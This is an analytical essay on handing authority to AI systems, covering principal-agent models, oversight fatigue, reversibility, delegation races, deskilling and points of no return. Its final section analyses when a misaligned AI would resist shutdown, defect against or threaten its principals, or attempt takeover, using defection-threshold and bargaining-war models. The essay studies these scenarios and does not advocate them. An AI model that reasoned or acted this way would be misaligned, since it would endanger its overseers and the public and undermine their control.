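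The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model of delegation, a principal hires an agent to find a project. The principal has probability E of learning what the possible projects are worth, and the agent has probability e. If the principal knows, she picks her favourite. If only the agent knows, it proposes its own favourite and the principal approves, because choosing blindly would probably be worse for her. If neither knows, they undertake no project. The agent therefore has real authority in (1 − E)e of cases.

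Suppose a grid engineer can properly study 80 of the AI's proposals a day, and the AI is well informed about 90% of all its proposals. With 100 proposals a day, E is 0.8 and the AI effectively decides 18% of them. With 800 a day, E drops to 0.1 and the AI's share rises to 81%, even though the engineer can still reject any proposal and no rule has changed.

Holding e at 0.9 is a simplification. In the full model, e rises as E falls, because an agent who expects less interference tries harder. Aghion and Tirole treat this as a benefit, and even conclude that the best-run organisations keep their managers overloaded. An AI presumably doesn't work harder because its supervisor is busy. If it doesn't, people who overload themselves with an AI's proposals lose control without gaining the extra effort.

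The model also gives a reason why people check good agents less. The principal's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where B is the value of her favourite project, αB is what she can expect from the agent's favourite, and g(E) is what it costs her to become informed. The closer the agent's aims are to hers, the closer α is to 1. She does best to keep investigating until g′(E) = (1 − αe)B, the point at which a little more checking costs as much as it gains. If α is 0.9 and e rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the marginal value of checking falls from 0.55B to about 0.11B. So even a sensible principal will check a better AI less, and laziness or awe needn't come into it.

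This is reasonable as long as the agent's worst proposal is merely second-best. The basic model assumes so, because the agent's favourite project is always worth something to the principal. The assumption fails for a power grid, where the harm from one terrible proposal could outweigh the benefits of all the good ones. Aghion and Tirole briefly consider a case in which one project would cause a loss. An uninformed principal can then still use her formal authority by approving nothing until the agent gives her verifiable evidence that its project isn't the harmful one. The engineer could likewise insist on a simulation showing that no power line will overload. She wouldn't have to understand the whole plan, but the simulation would have to be sound and shouldn't come from the AI alone.

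Urgency also makes review worse. In one version of the model, the principal investigates only after hearing the proposal, and each day of delay costs money. The sooner the opportunity expires, the less time she spends investigating. If she trusts the agent enough, she approves the proposal without investigating.

Aghion and Tirole's principal is rational, but real people also defer to machines out of automation bias, as they did in the annotation experiment. Adding a person to an AI doesn't reliably improve the result either. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) cites a large meta-analysis in which human-AI teams often did no better than the better of the two alone. That finding concerns average performance, so a human reviewer might still prevent a rare disaster, but somebody has to show that the reviewer would.

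Tomašev and colleagues warn that if an AI asks for approval too often, people start approving by habit, much as hospital staff ignore alarms that are usually false. They propose letting routine tasks run without interruption and requiring a written justification or manual intervention when the system is uncertain or meets something unexpected. This depends on the system recognising its own uncertainty, and they acknowledge that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. The worst errors might therefore be among those that pass without a check. They also warn against "moral crumple zones", in which an organisation gives a person no meaningful control over the outcome but leaves them to take the blame for it.

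Poor review can even make an AI look better. Suppose agreement in the Utah pilot means the share of prescriptions that the reviewing doctor approves, that the AI is right 90% of the time, and that the doctor approves every correct prescription. If the doctor catches every error, agreement will be 90% and the AI will miss the 95% target, but if the doctor catches only half the errors, agreement will rise to 95% and the AI will pass. Adding a second doctor who independently misses half the errors would help, because both doctors would approve only 92.5% of prescriptions, which is below the target. But two doctors who both trust the AI may well miss the same errors, so it would be safer for each to write down their own prescription before seeing the AI's.

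A board that never contradicts its adviser may be the extreme case, with E close to zero, or the directors may still have the real authority because the adviser has learned to recommend only what they already want. The voting record would look the same either way. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by how often principals overrule their agents, but they add that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, because agents hold back proposals they expect to fail. The board could be tested by slipping a deliberately bad recommendation into its papers and seeing whether anyone objects.

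### Whether people can undo an error

An error is reversible if people can repair the damage without excessive expense or hardship. If the grid AI wrongly disconnects a district for ten minutes, most of the harm ends when engineers reconnect it. If the AI instead burns out the district's main transformer by overloading it, the first ten minutes look the same to residents, but they may be without normal supply until somebody builds a replacement transformer.

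In what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent starts projects without asking, and the principal can stop them later at some cost. She will do so only when the mistake is worse than the cost of reversing it. That is sensible for each decision, but the losses can add up, so someone has to track the total. If reversing a decision costs $5 million, a company will leave in place any mistake that costs it $4 million. Forty such mistakes cost $160 million, even though reversing any one of them would have cost more than it saved.

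Tomašev and colleagues make the response to a failed task depend on whether the task is reversible. If it is, the system can automatically give it to another agent. If the task is irreversible and critical, the system must stop at once or call in a person. Stopping can't undo a completed action, so they also want agents to get explicit confirmation before doing anything irreversible or highly consequential.

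This is hard to reconcile with their warning about approval requests. Their examples of irreversible tasks include sending an external email, and if an office assistant asked before every email, its user would soon click "yes" out of habit. Confirmation probably has to be reserved for actions that are both irreversible and seriously harmful, so somebody has to decide beforehand which ones those are.

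The Utah pilot does well on this condition, because a patient can stop using a cream and most skin reactions to one will heal. The adviser's errors vary in how easily they can be undone. A board can reverse a bad price rise within a week, but it can't recover a division it has sold once the buyer has dismissed the staff. Withdrawing an AI's authority is a separate matter from undoing its errors, and can be hard for other reasons, such as lost skills.

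### Loosening oversight in stages

Utah's approach is to relax oversight as evidence of safety comes in. Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents in general, with strict limits on agents that have not yet earned trust and little intervention for those with a good reputation. How well this works depends on the kind of error people are worried about.

Even for prescriptions, the details of a delegation affect how dangerous it is. In Utah's Doctronic pilot, an AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Doctors review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead gives the first threshold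 as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. A threshold for each class is much stricter, because with a single count for the whole pilot, the AI could start renewing a rarely used class of drug alone before any doctor had seen it handle one. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

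A clean record also has limits as evidence. Suppose Nolla's AI handles 500 patients without a serious adverse event. If the true rate were one in 170, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. So 500 patients can rule out a high rate of serious harm with some confidence, but not a rate of one in a thousand. That may be good enough for acne cream, since a doctor will examine any serious reaction and the state can end the pilot.

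Utah's scheme works for frequent, small errors, because people see some of them early and survive them all. It isn't good enough for the grid. Suppose a grid AI would cause a catastrophic blackout once every ten years on average. It would have about an 87% chance of getting through its first 500 days without one. An operator who copied Utah's scheme and withdrew the engineers after 500 good days would therefore usually withdraw them from a system that was going to fail.

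Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An AI running a power grid could earn an equally misleading reputation without any trickery if its first few years happened to pass without an emergency. Its operators would learn more by testing it on simulated emergencies, as long as they could work out which emergencies to simulate.

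## Why authority is handed over and why it is hard to take back

Narrow permissions, careful review and emergency drills all cost money and slow an AI down, so whoever runs one always has some reason to skip them. People might also free an AI themselves, or even put it in charge of a large company, whereas in the classic takeover story it has to break out of its developers' containment. Sotala lists five reasons they might do so: profit or competition, crime or terrorism, ethics, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperation.

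### Five reasons for letting an AI act on its own

An AI that ran a company could think faster than human managers, take in more information and avoid office politics. Sotala expects large, established companies to hesitate to use one because they have more to lose from a malfunction than startups do. If startups do well with it, the established companies will feel pressure to follow. Handing over decisions could also become tempting in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4's help and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital manager who saw only those figures might decide to remove the doctor, although real patients don't come with their information already written up as a case.

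Criminals and terrorists need less control over AI systems than most users do. An extortion gang might want software that picks its own victims, so that the police have fewer messages to trace. A group that wants mass destruction may not care whether it can call off the attack. Few people have such aims, but rules about responsible delegation would hardly affect them.

People might hand authority to an AI for ethical reasons. Some philosophers already discuss whether machines could have moral rights, and Sotala suggests that a designer might come to see an AI as something like a child and feel that it deserved its freedom, even while knowing that it couldn't suffer.

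Developers may be confident in an AI because they think it is too weak to do harm or because they think it has good values. They could be right on either count, but good values are hard to verify. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He has no adult he can trust, and he can't tell from interviews or work trials which applicants are honest and which only seem so. The comparison is about AI far more capable than its overseers, and people can test weaker systems better than an eight-year-old can test a chief executive.

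Someone who is dying or losing a war might free an AI they know to be dangerous. A general who expects to be executed would see even a 5% chance of rescue as worth taking, however much harm the AI might do to everyone else.

Competition differs from the other motives because it can push a company into a delegation that the company itself considers a mistake.

### The delegation game

Suppose two delivery companies supply a region with food and medicine, and each is considering whether to let an AI run its operations without human approval. Doing so would save that company $3 million but create a risk of failures that spread through the ports and warehouses both companies use. The expected cost of that risk is $4 million, split equally between the companies. The table gives the payoffs in millions of dollars, with company A's first and company B's second.

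| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A delegates | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

A does better by delegating whatever B does. If B keeps people in charge, A gets 1 instead of 0 by delegating, and if B delegates too, A loses 1 instead of 2. The same is true for B, so both delegate and lose 1, although both would have had 0 if they had kept people in charge. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

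*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes the same structure in a model of jobs. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the whole saving, but the workers then spend less, and the N firms in the sector share the lost sales, so each firm bears only 1/N of the loss it causes. If every task is equally easy to automate, the firms can end up replacing their entire workforces even though all of them would earn more by holding back. The paper is about lost demand, not lost control, but the same arithmetic applies to any harm that competitors share equally. If delegation saves a firm b and causes a total harm of h, the dilemma arises when b is greater than h/N but less than h. A monopolist would hold back in that case because it would bear all of h.

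Individual users can fall into a similar trap. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that each person saves effort by not checking an AI's work, but that together they lower the standards everyone relies on.

The result depends on several assumptions. Delegation has to give an advantage, which it won't if the AI is unreliable. Enough of the harm has to fall on others. Knight Capital lost its own money, and a firm that expected to bear all the losses from a failure would have good reason to be careful. The result also depends on the companies choosing once, at the same time, without being able to make binding promises.

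An agreement alone doesn't change the outcome in the table, because each company gains 1 by breaking it. It might hold if the companies face the same choice every year. Suppose each promises to keep people in charge until the other delegates, and then to delegate for good. A company that breaks the promise gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year, so keeping the promise is better for any company that expects more than one further year of competition. But this works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and a company can easily hide that it has delegated by calling its AI an adviser. The agreement also fails if the first company to delegate would win the market outright, since the other could no longer punish it.

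Some contests of this kind are stag hunts rather than prisoner's dilemmas, meaning that each side is glad to cooperate if it is sure the other will. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI systems, models the adoption of safe practices this way. The delivery companies would be in a stag hunt if delegating first brought no advantage and only the last to delegate lost out. They would then need only a credible promise from one another not to delegate. But *GT-HarmBench* models a negotiation between two rival states over autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would be better off with a strict, verifiable limit than in a race, but each most fears being the only one to hold back, and no court can enforce a treaty between them.

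Liability makes each company pay for the harm it does to the other. In the table, that adds an expected charge of 2, so delegating now costs a company 1 more than it gains, whatever its rival does. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach the equivalent result for jobs. Of the six policies they compare, only a tax equal to the loss each firm imposes on the others removes the problem. Taxes on capital income and a universal basic income do not change the incentive to automate.

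Liability after a catastrophe deters companies less than a tax in advance, because the company responsible may be unable to pay. Suppose delegation carries a 1% chance of a disaster that costs each company 200. If the company responsible has only 50 left afterwards, its expected charge falls from 2 to 0.5, and delegation becomes profitable again.

The table also leaves out the public. If most of the harm fell on people outside both companies, both might be happy to delegate, and an agreement between them would not protect those people. Regulation can deal with this because it doesn't need the companies' consent, though a rule in one country may move the business to another.

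### How far delegation has gone

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published detailed figures on how people use their AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its coding agent, Claude Code, and nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. The median stretch that Claude Code worked alone was about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before shortening somewhat. They grew steadily, without a jump at each new model, which suggests that the growth came partly from users letting the agent do more of what it could already do.

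OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026, 25.6% of individual users of Codex, the company's agent, had given it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share had risen almost tenfold since the start of the year. More than 10% of users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. But over four weeks, fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users used Codex, compared with 17.3% of users in organisations and almost everyone at OpenAI.

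People also approve fewer actions by hand as they gain experience. New Claude Code users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

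Later figures from the company are less reassuring about manual approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

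In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, so many users now delegate the checking along with the work. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and testers in an artificial project had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Even so, the gap is large enough that manual approval probably gave many users little protection. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

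Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled, and no other field accounts for more than a few per cent. About 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude produced these figures by classifying the records, and Anthropic found that it often overestimated human involvement, so the true share with a person involved is probably lower. Anthropic also couldn't always tell real actions from tests, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later.

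The figures have a more serious gap for catastrophic risk. Anthropic left out groups of similar actions that came from too few customers, so a single agent in charge of a regional power grid might not appear. Even if it did, it would barely change an average over a million actions. Usage figures also don't cover advisory power, since a board that follows an AI's advice performs the action itself. The figures are good evidence that people are delegating larger tasks with less step-by-step approval, but only weak evidence about how many dangerous functions they have handed over.

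### What makes withdrawal costly

AI Impacts sensibly counters worries about delegation by pointing out that people own plenty of software far better than they are at its task, and it doesn't generally disempower them. An accountant whose spreadsheet program fails can buy another one. Taking authority back becomes hard only when the people, the alternatives or the competition have changed since it was handed over.

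People may lose the skill to do the work themselves. In a Polish study, doctors became worse at performing colonoscopies without AI after they began using it routinely. The share of unassisted examinations in which they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats this as a signal rather than proof, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes, such as different patients.

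A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI that highlights possible polyps, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% after they stopped using it. For the experienced doctors, it hardly changed, at 28.3% before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

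The two studies conflict less than they seem. The Norwegian results are uncertain enough to allow for a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after losing the AI. Skill loss is therefore plausible but not established, at least for this task. Neither study shows what twenty years of assistance would do, or how well doctors would cope without it if they had always worked with it.

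Organisations may also give up the means of working without AI. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI support for breast screening raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. A screening programme would have good reason to adopt it. But if the programme then reduced its staff to match, going back to the old method would require about 79% more reading than the remaining staff could do, and training new radiologists takes years.

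Switching back from AI can become harder over time even if no staff are dismissed. The economist Brian Arthur, whose work Hila extends to AI, showed that an inferior technology can be the better choice once most people have adopted it, because they know how to use it, other products fit it and large-scale production makes it cheap. Something similar may be starting with AI agents. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users rely on "skills", which are saved instructions for complex work, and Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A company could probably move its saved instructions to another supplier's AI, but going back to having people do the work would be much harder.

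Competition also makes authority harder to take back. Once both delivery companies have delegated, each loses 1. If A alone returns to human control, it loses 2, so it will keep delegating even if returning is free. Now suppose returning costs each company 1.5 in hiring and retraining. Even a perfectly enforced agreement to return together would leave each at −1.5, which is worse than the current −1. An agreement to keep human control would have benefited both before they delegated. Liability also becomes less effective after delegation, because a charge of just over 1 would have stopped the companies from delegating, but reversing the decision now requires a charge of more than 2.5.

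### The point of no return

A delegation passes its point of no return when people can no longer realistically take back the AI's authority. This happens when restoring the function under human control would take longer than people could survive, or tolerate, being without it. They may still be able to switch the AI off.

Imagine a grid operator with 100 engineers who can balance the grid by hand, a job that takes at least 40 of them. An AI takes over the job, and each year 10% of the remaining engineers retire or leave without being replaced. By the ninth year, only 39 are left. Training more would take three years, and the region can't go that long without electricity. Customers notice no change, because the power supply is just as reliable in the tenth year as it was in the eighth. If the AI begins to fail in the fifteenth year, people will date the crisis from then, although the operator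 lost the ability to run the grid by hand six years earlier.

A company can miss this point because it usually measures how well the AI works, not how well the company could manage without it. To check this, the grid operator would have to count its remaining engineers or run the grid by hand for a day every year.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, makes a similar argument about governments. Each crisis draws experts and money away from long-term work, until the government's ability to judge for itself falls below a threshold. Rebuilding that ability would mean spending heavily on people who are slower than the AI, which Sahoo thinks no rational institution would do. But institutions do pay for abilities they rarely use. Airlines train pilots for engine failures that most will never experience, although regulators require it.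 In Sahoo's simulation, governments reach the threshold after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if they have procedures for contesting the AI's decisions. Those numbers depend on the model's assumptions and shouldn't count as forecasts.

The point of no return isn't completely fixed. People tolerate hardship in wartime that they would refuse in peacetime, and an operator that notices the problem early can hire engineers again. Passing that point doesn't mean that a disaster will follow, because the AI may keep working well, but the principal can no longer respond if it doesn't.

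### Two historical cases

In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, built up a large force of mamluks, soldiers he had bought as young slaves and trained. They owed their position to him and had no local families, so he had reason to think them more loyal than other troops. He died in 1249 during a French crusade against Egypt, and the mamluks played a leading part in defeating the invaders. His heir, Turanshah, began giving important posts to his own followers. In May 1250 a group of mamluks killed Turanshah, and mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until 1517.

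Al-Salih had delegated only armed force, but that allowed the mamluks to seize the other functions of government. The dynasty had probably lost its chance to take that power back before anyone saw a crisis between it and the mamluks, because al-Salih's son Turanshah had no comparable army and could hardly have disbanded his best troops during an invasion. The mamluks' loyalty to al-Salih, who had bought them, also didn't pass to Turanshah.

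The analogy fails in part because the mamluks had ordinary human ambitions for rank and wealth, while it is disputed whether an AI would want power. Developers can also try to inspect an AI's mind and retrain it, which Turanshah couldn't do with his soldiers. And many rulers employed slave soldiers without losing their thrones, so one coup can't show how often delegating power this way ends badly.

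The East India Company came closer to partial delegation. In 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces in return for a yearly payment. Bengal's own ruler, the nawab, kept formal responsibility for justice and public order. The taxes paid for an army that protected the Company's hold on them, and within a decade the Company had stopped paying the emperor. It kept collecting taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769–70. Contemporaries put the deaths at about ten million, which many historians now think is too high. Drought started the famine, but the case shows that control of a single function can contribute to death on a vast scale without anyone dominating the world.

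The emperor had little choice, however. The Company had defeated his forces the year before, so he was largely granting what it could already take. The Company also had ships, money and the backing of the British government. An AI that holds only the access its principal gave it would start from a much weaker position.

The British Parliament, not the emperor, eventually took away the Company's authority. Parliament controlled the Company's charter. In 1773 it lent the Company £1.4 million with conditions attached, and in 1784 it put a government board in charge of the Company's political decisions. The charter came up for renewal every twenty years, and Parliament used the renewals of 1813 and 1833 to end first the Company's monopoly of trade with India and then its trading altogether. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's territories and armies to the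 Crown.

Parliament succeeded partly because it had its own armed forces and could keep most of the Company's officials in their posts. The expiry dates on the Company's powers also helped, because the Company had to ask for renewal and Parliament could review the powers without waiting for a scandal. (Utah's agreement with Nolla similarly lasts only twelve months.) But the process took 85 years and a war, and authority passed to another foreign ruler rather than back to Indians. The comparison is also too optimistic about AI, because the Company's directors lived within reach of British courts and its shareholders accepted continued dividends, whereas nobody knows whether threats or payments would work on a misaligned AI. A government that removed such an AI would also lose the system doing the officials' work.

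### Proposed rules on shutdown and human control

A law could require a person to approve everything an AI agent does. Anthropic argues against this because it would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its experiment with dangerous commands supports its argument. Sahoo would go much further to preserve human ability, protecting budgets for long-term work and requiring people to deliberate on some decisions themselves, even though this would be slow and wasteful. That addresses the loss of skill directly, but a government that adopted it alone would face delays and waste that its rivals avoided.

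Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which covers the company's own models, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. In October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, added that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, The Next Web).

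If training can reliably produce such models, these rules would remove one obstacle to withdrawal, an AI that resists it, but operators would still depend on the AI. If a grid AI shuts down when ordered and nobody can replace it, the shutdown causes the blackout that the operator fears. Stopping a model mid-task can also be dangerous, for instance if it has disconnected one power line and not yet connected another. An operator would need a tested way to hand over control as well as a model that follows the order, and someone would have to decide who may give that order when the company, its customer and the government disagree.

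The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed an agreement between states called the "Manchester Compact". His office said in a November 2026 statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek it. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. States in the delegation game need disclosure and checks because they can't keep a bargain going if they can't see who has broken it. The proposal doesn't yet settle what would count as human control, who would inspect military systems, or what would happen to a state that broke the agreement. It would also have to deal with functions that people have already handed over and could no longer run themselves.

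Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). A parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. Waiting makes sense if Britain fears that its companies would lose business by holding back alone, but it also gives them more time to become dependent on AI before any rule applies.

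## When an AI that cannot win outright would still turn on its principals

A shutdown rule works only if the AI complies. A misaligned AI might refuse, but even one that wants more power can have good reasons to behave, much as most employees who resent their company don't steal from it. Its choice depends on what it could gain, what it could lose and how well it would do by cooperating.

### Why the argument is simple for an AI that can easily win

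Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) sets out when it would be rational for an AI to try to take over the world. The AI has to choose its actions by planning, carry out its plans, and understand the world well enough to think of taking over. It also has to care about some outcome far enough in the future for the power to be useful. For example, a takeover that needs a month won't help an AI that has five minutes to fetch a coffee.

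An AI that meets these conditions compares its best takeover plan with its best plan that leaves people in charge. Five factors decide the comparison:

- the AI's estimate of its chance of success
- the value it places on the world it would control if it succeeded
- how bad failure would be for it
- its inhibitions about the means, such as lying or killing
- how much it would get by cooperating

The same comparison applies to smaller grabs for power, such as resisting a shutdown or obtaining extra computing time, which are more realistic for an AI with partial power.

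An AI that can easily take over hardly needs to weigh any of this. In an example of Bostrom's, an AI that only has to make one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Gaining almost nothing is reason enough because the takeover has no downside for the AI. Carlsmith points out that the plan would look much worse if it carried even a 1% chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip.

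Inhibitions also matter more when an AI has few ways to take over. With many options, an AI that has learned not to lie might find one that involves no lying, or only deception that it doesn't count as lying. If its only option is to deceive the engineers who supervise it, the same inhibition could stop it. Carlsmith thinks fairly imprecise training might be enough to stop the AI in some of these cases.

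Power may also be worth less to an AI if seizing it would do a lot of damage. Someone might gladly accept a peaceful kingdom as a gift but not want one they could get only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Similarly, an AI might not want to seize a country's power grid if doing so would wreck the factories that make the AI's chips.

An AI without a decisive advantage has more reasons to cooperate, but people need to know much more about it to predict whether it will.

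### The defection threshold

A short formula makes the comparison clearer, if the AI maximises expected value. Let S be the value of success to the AI, F the value of failure, N the value of cooperating, and p its estimate of the chance of success. Defecting is worth pS + (1 − p)F, which is more than N when p is greater than

p* = (N − F)/(S − F).

This p* is the defection threshold. With S = 100, F = 0 and N = 40, it is 40%, so the AI cooperates if it thinks it has a 30% chance of succeeding and defects if it thinks it has a 50% chance. The table shows how the threshold changes.

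| Situation | S | F | N | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40% |
| Failure is much worse for the AI | 100 | −100 | 40 | 70% |
| The AI dislikes the means, at a cost of 20 | 80 | −20 | 40 | 60% |
| The AI expects a rival AI to prevail | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5% |

In the third row, the cost comes off both S and F because the AI has to lie whether or not the plan works.

An AI that expects its developer to replace it may turn on the developer however small its chance of success. If the replacement won't pursue the AI's goal, cooperating is worth no more to the AI than trying and failing, so any chance of success is worth taking. A company is sensible to promptly discard every model it finds to be misaligned, but this policy also gives a misaligned model less reason to wait.

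People can influence both sides of the comparison. Carlsmith distinguishes option control, which shapes what an AI is able to do, from motivation control, which shapes what it wants. Societies similarly prevent crime by making theft difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Limited permissions lower p, and training might lower S or add inhibitions.

People disagree about how large N would be. In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI could get much of what it wants lawfully, by selling its services and buying as many paperclips as it can afford, and that war would be wasteful and risky by comparison, even for an AI that would probably win. Another commenter thinks N is close to zero, because the AI's values would hardly overlap with ours and people couldn't credibly promise it a share of the future. Barnett's proposal also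 works only if an AI can keep what it earns, which current law doesn't allow.

The formula is of limited use in deciding what to delegate, because nobody can yet measure S, F and N in a model. The numbers above only illustrate the logic. Another limit is that p is the AI's chance of achieving its goal, which can be far lower than its chance of doing great harm. Suppose the grid-balancing AI threatens blackouts unless the government gives it more computing power. If the government refuses and the AI carries out the threat, hospitals lose power even though engineers then remove the AI and it gains nothing.

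### Desperate AIs

The last row of the table corresponds to the scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs". Many developers build AI systems, most of them misaligned and none enormously capable. Many of these AIs reason that some other system is probably stronger. They defect with little hope of success, because they think they would have even less chance of achieving their goals if they didn't defect. Several do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

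Waiting normally helps a misaligned AI, since it can gather resources and look trustworthy, but the risk that a rival takes over first can make it better to act now. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of success today and would have a 15% chance in a year, but there is an 80% chance that a rival will have taken over by then. Waiting gives it only a 0.2 × 15%, or 3%, chance, which is less than the 5% it has today. If it also expects the rival to destroy it, cooperating is worth no more to it than a failed attempt, so any chance of success would be enough for it to act.

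Sotala notes that an AI might want only enough autonomy to defend itself against stronger AIs, not control of the world. That autonomy is easier to get, so an AI could have a reasonable chance of it even with no chance of world domination.

The scenario needs demanding assumptions. The AI has to believe that a rival will win and leave it almost nothing, and that its own principals can't prevent this. If people could stop the rival, the AI might do better by warning them. It might also join the rival, though collusion between AIs raises its own problems. Sotala offers the scenario as one of several examples and gives no probability for it. The scenario mainly shows that a weak AI won't necessarily wait to turn on its principals, and that people can make all their AI systems safer by being visibly able to stop any one of them.

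### Bargaining instead of fighting

The threshold holds for a fixed N, but people can raise N by offering the AI a better deal. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* studies such deals with the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why states with conflicting interests usually don't fight. The paper is about AIs with roughly human-level power, acting alone or together.

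Suppose that people and an AI are in conflict over resources worth 1 in total. The AI would win a war with probability 0.3, and war would cost each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the AI and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to people. Any peaceful split that gives the AI between 0.2 and 0.4 is better for both. (Goldstein has war destroy a share d of the resources instead. The range then runs from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), although the paper misprints the upper end.)

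War can still happen if the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chance at 0.6, it will demand at least 0.5, while people who put it at 0.3 will offer at most 0.4. Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is unusually likely because there has never been a war between people and AI to learn from, and a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely an AI is to win one. Both sides also have a reason to bluff. Many people might assume that an AI could never be more than a docile tool, and so see nothing to negotiate about.

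A change in power can cause war even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose everyone expects the AI's chance of winning a war to rise from 0.3 today to 0.8 next year, and that fighting would lose each side 0.1 of what is at stake. If people give the AI a 0.3 share today, they keep 0.7 this year. Next year, war would be worth 0.7 to the AI, so it can threaten to fight unless it gets at least that much, which leaves people with 0.3 or less from then on. War today is worth 0.6 to people, so they will prefer to fight now unless one good year makes up for all the later ones. The AI can foresee this and may strike first.

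A binding promise from the AI could prevent this. If it committed to taking 0.3 permanently, people would keep 0.7, which is more than the 0.6 they expect from war, and the AI would get more than the 0.2 that war today is worth to it. But it is hard to see what would hold the AI to the promise once it was stronger. An off-switch is the obvious candidate, but Goldstein points out that accepting one would weaken the AI, so the bargain meant to settle the conflict would itself shift power. States have fought over objects they expected to shift the balance of power, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

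Sudden jumps in ability are the most dangerous, since gradual change gives both sides time to adjust their terms. Goldstein therefore recommends measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and preventing AI systems from improving AI systems. Another proposal is to give AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, which could provide a clear boundary for limiting a war. Human wars often stay limited because both sides recognise the same stopping places, such as a border, a shoreline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. A war with AIs may lack these, because AIs may have no civilians and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

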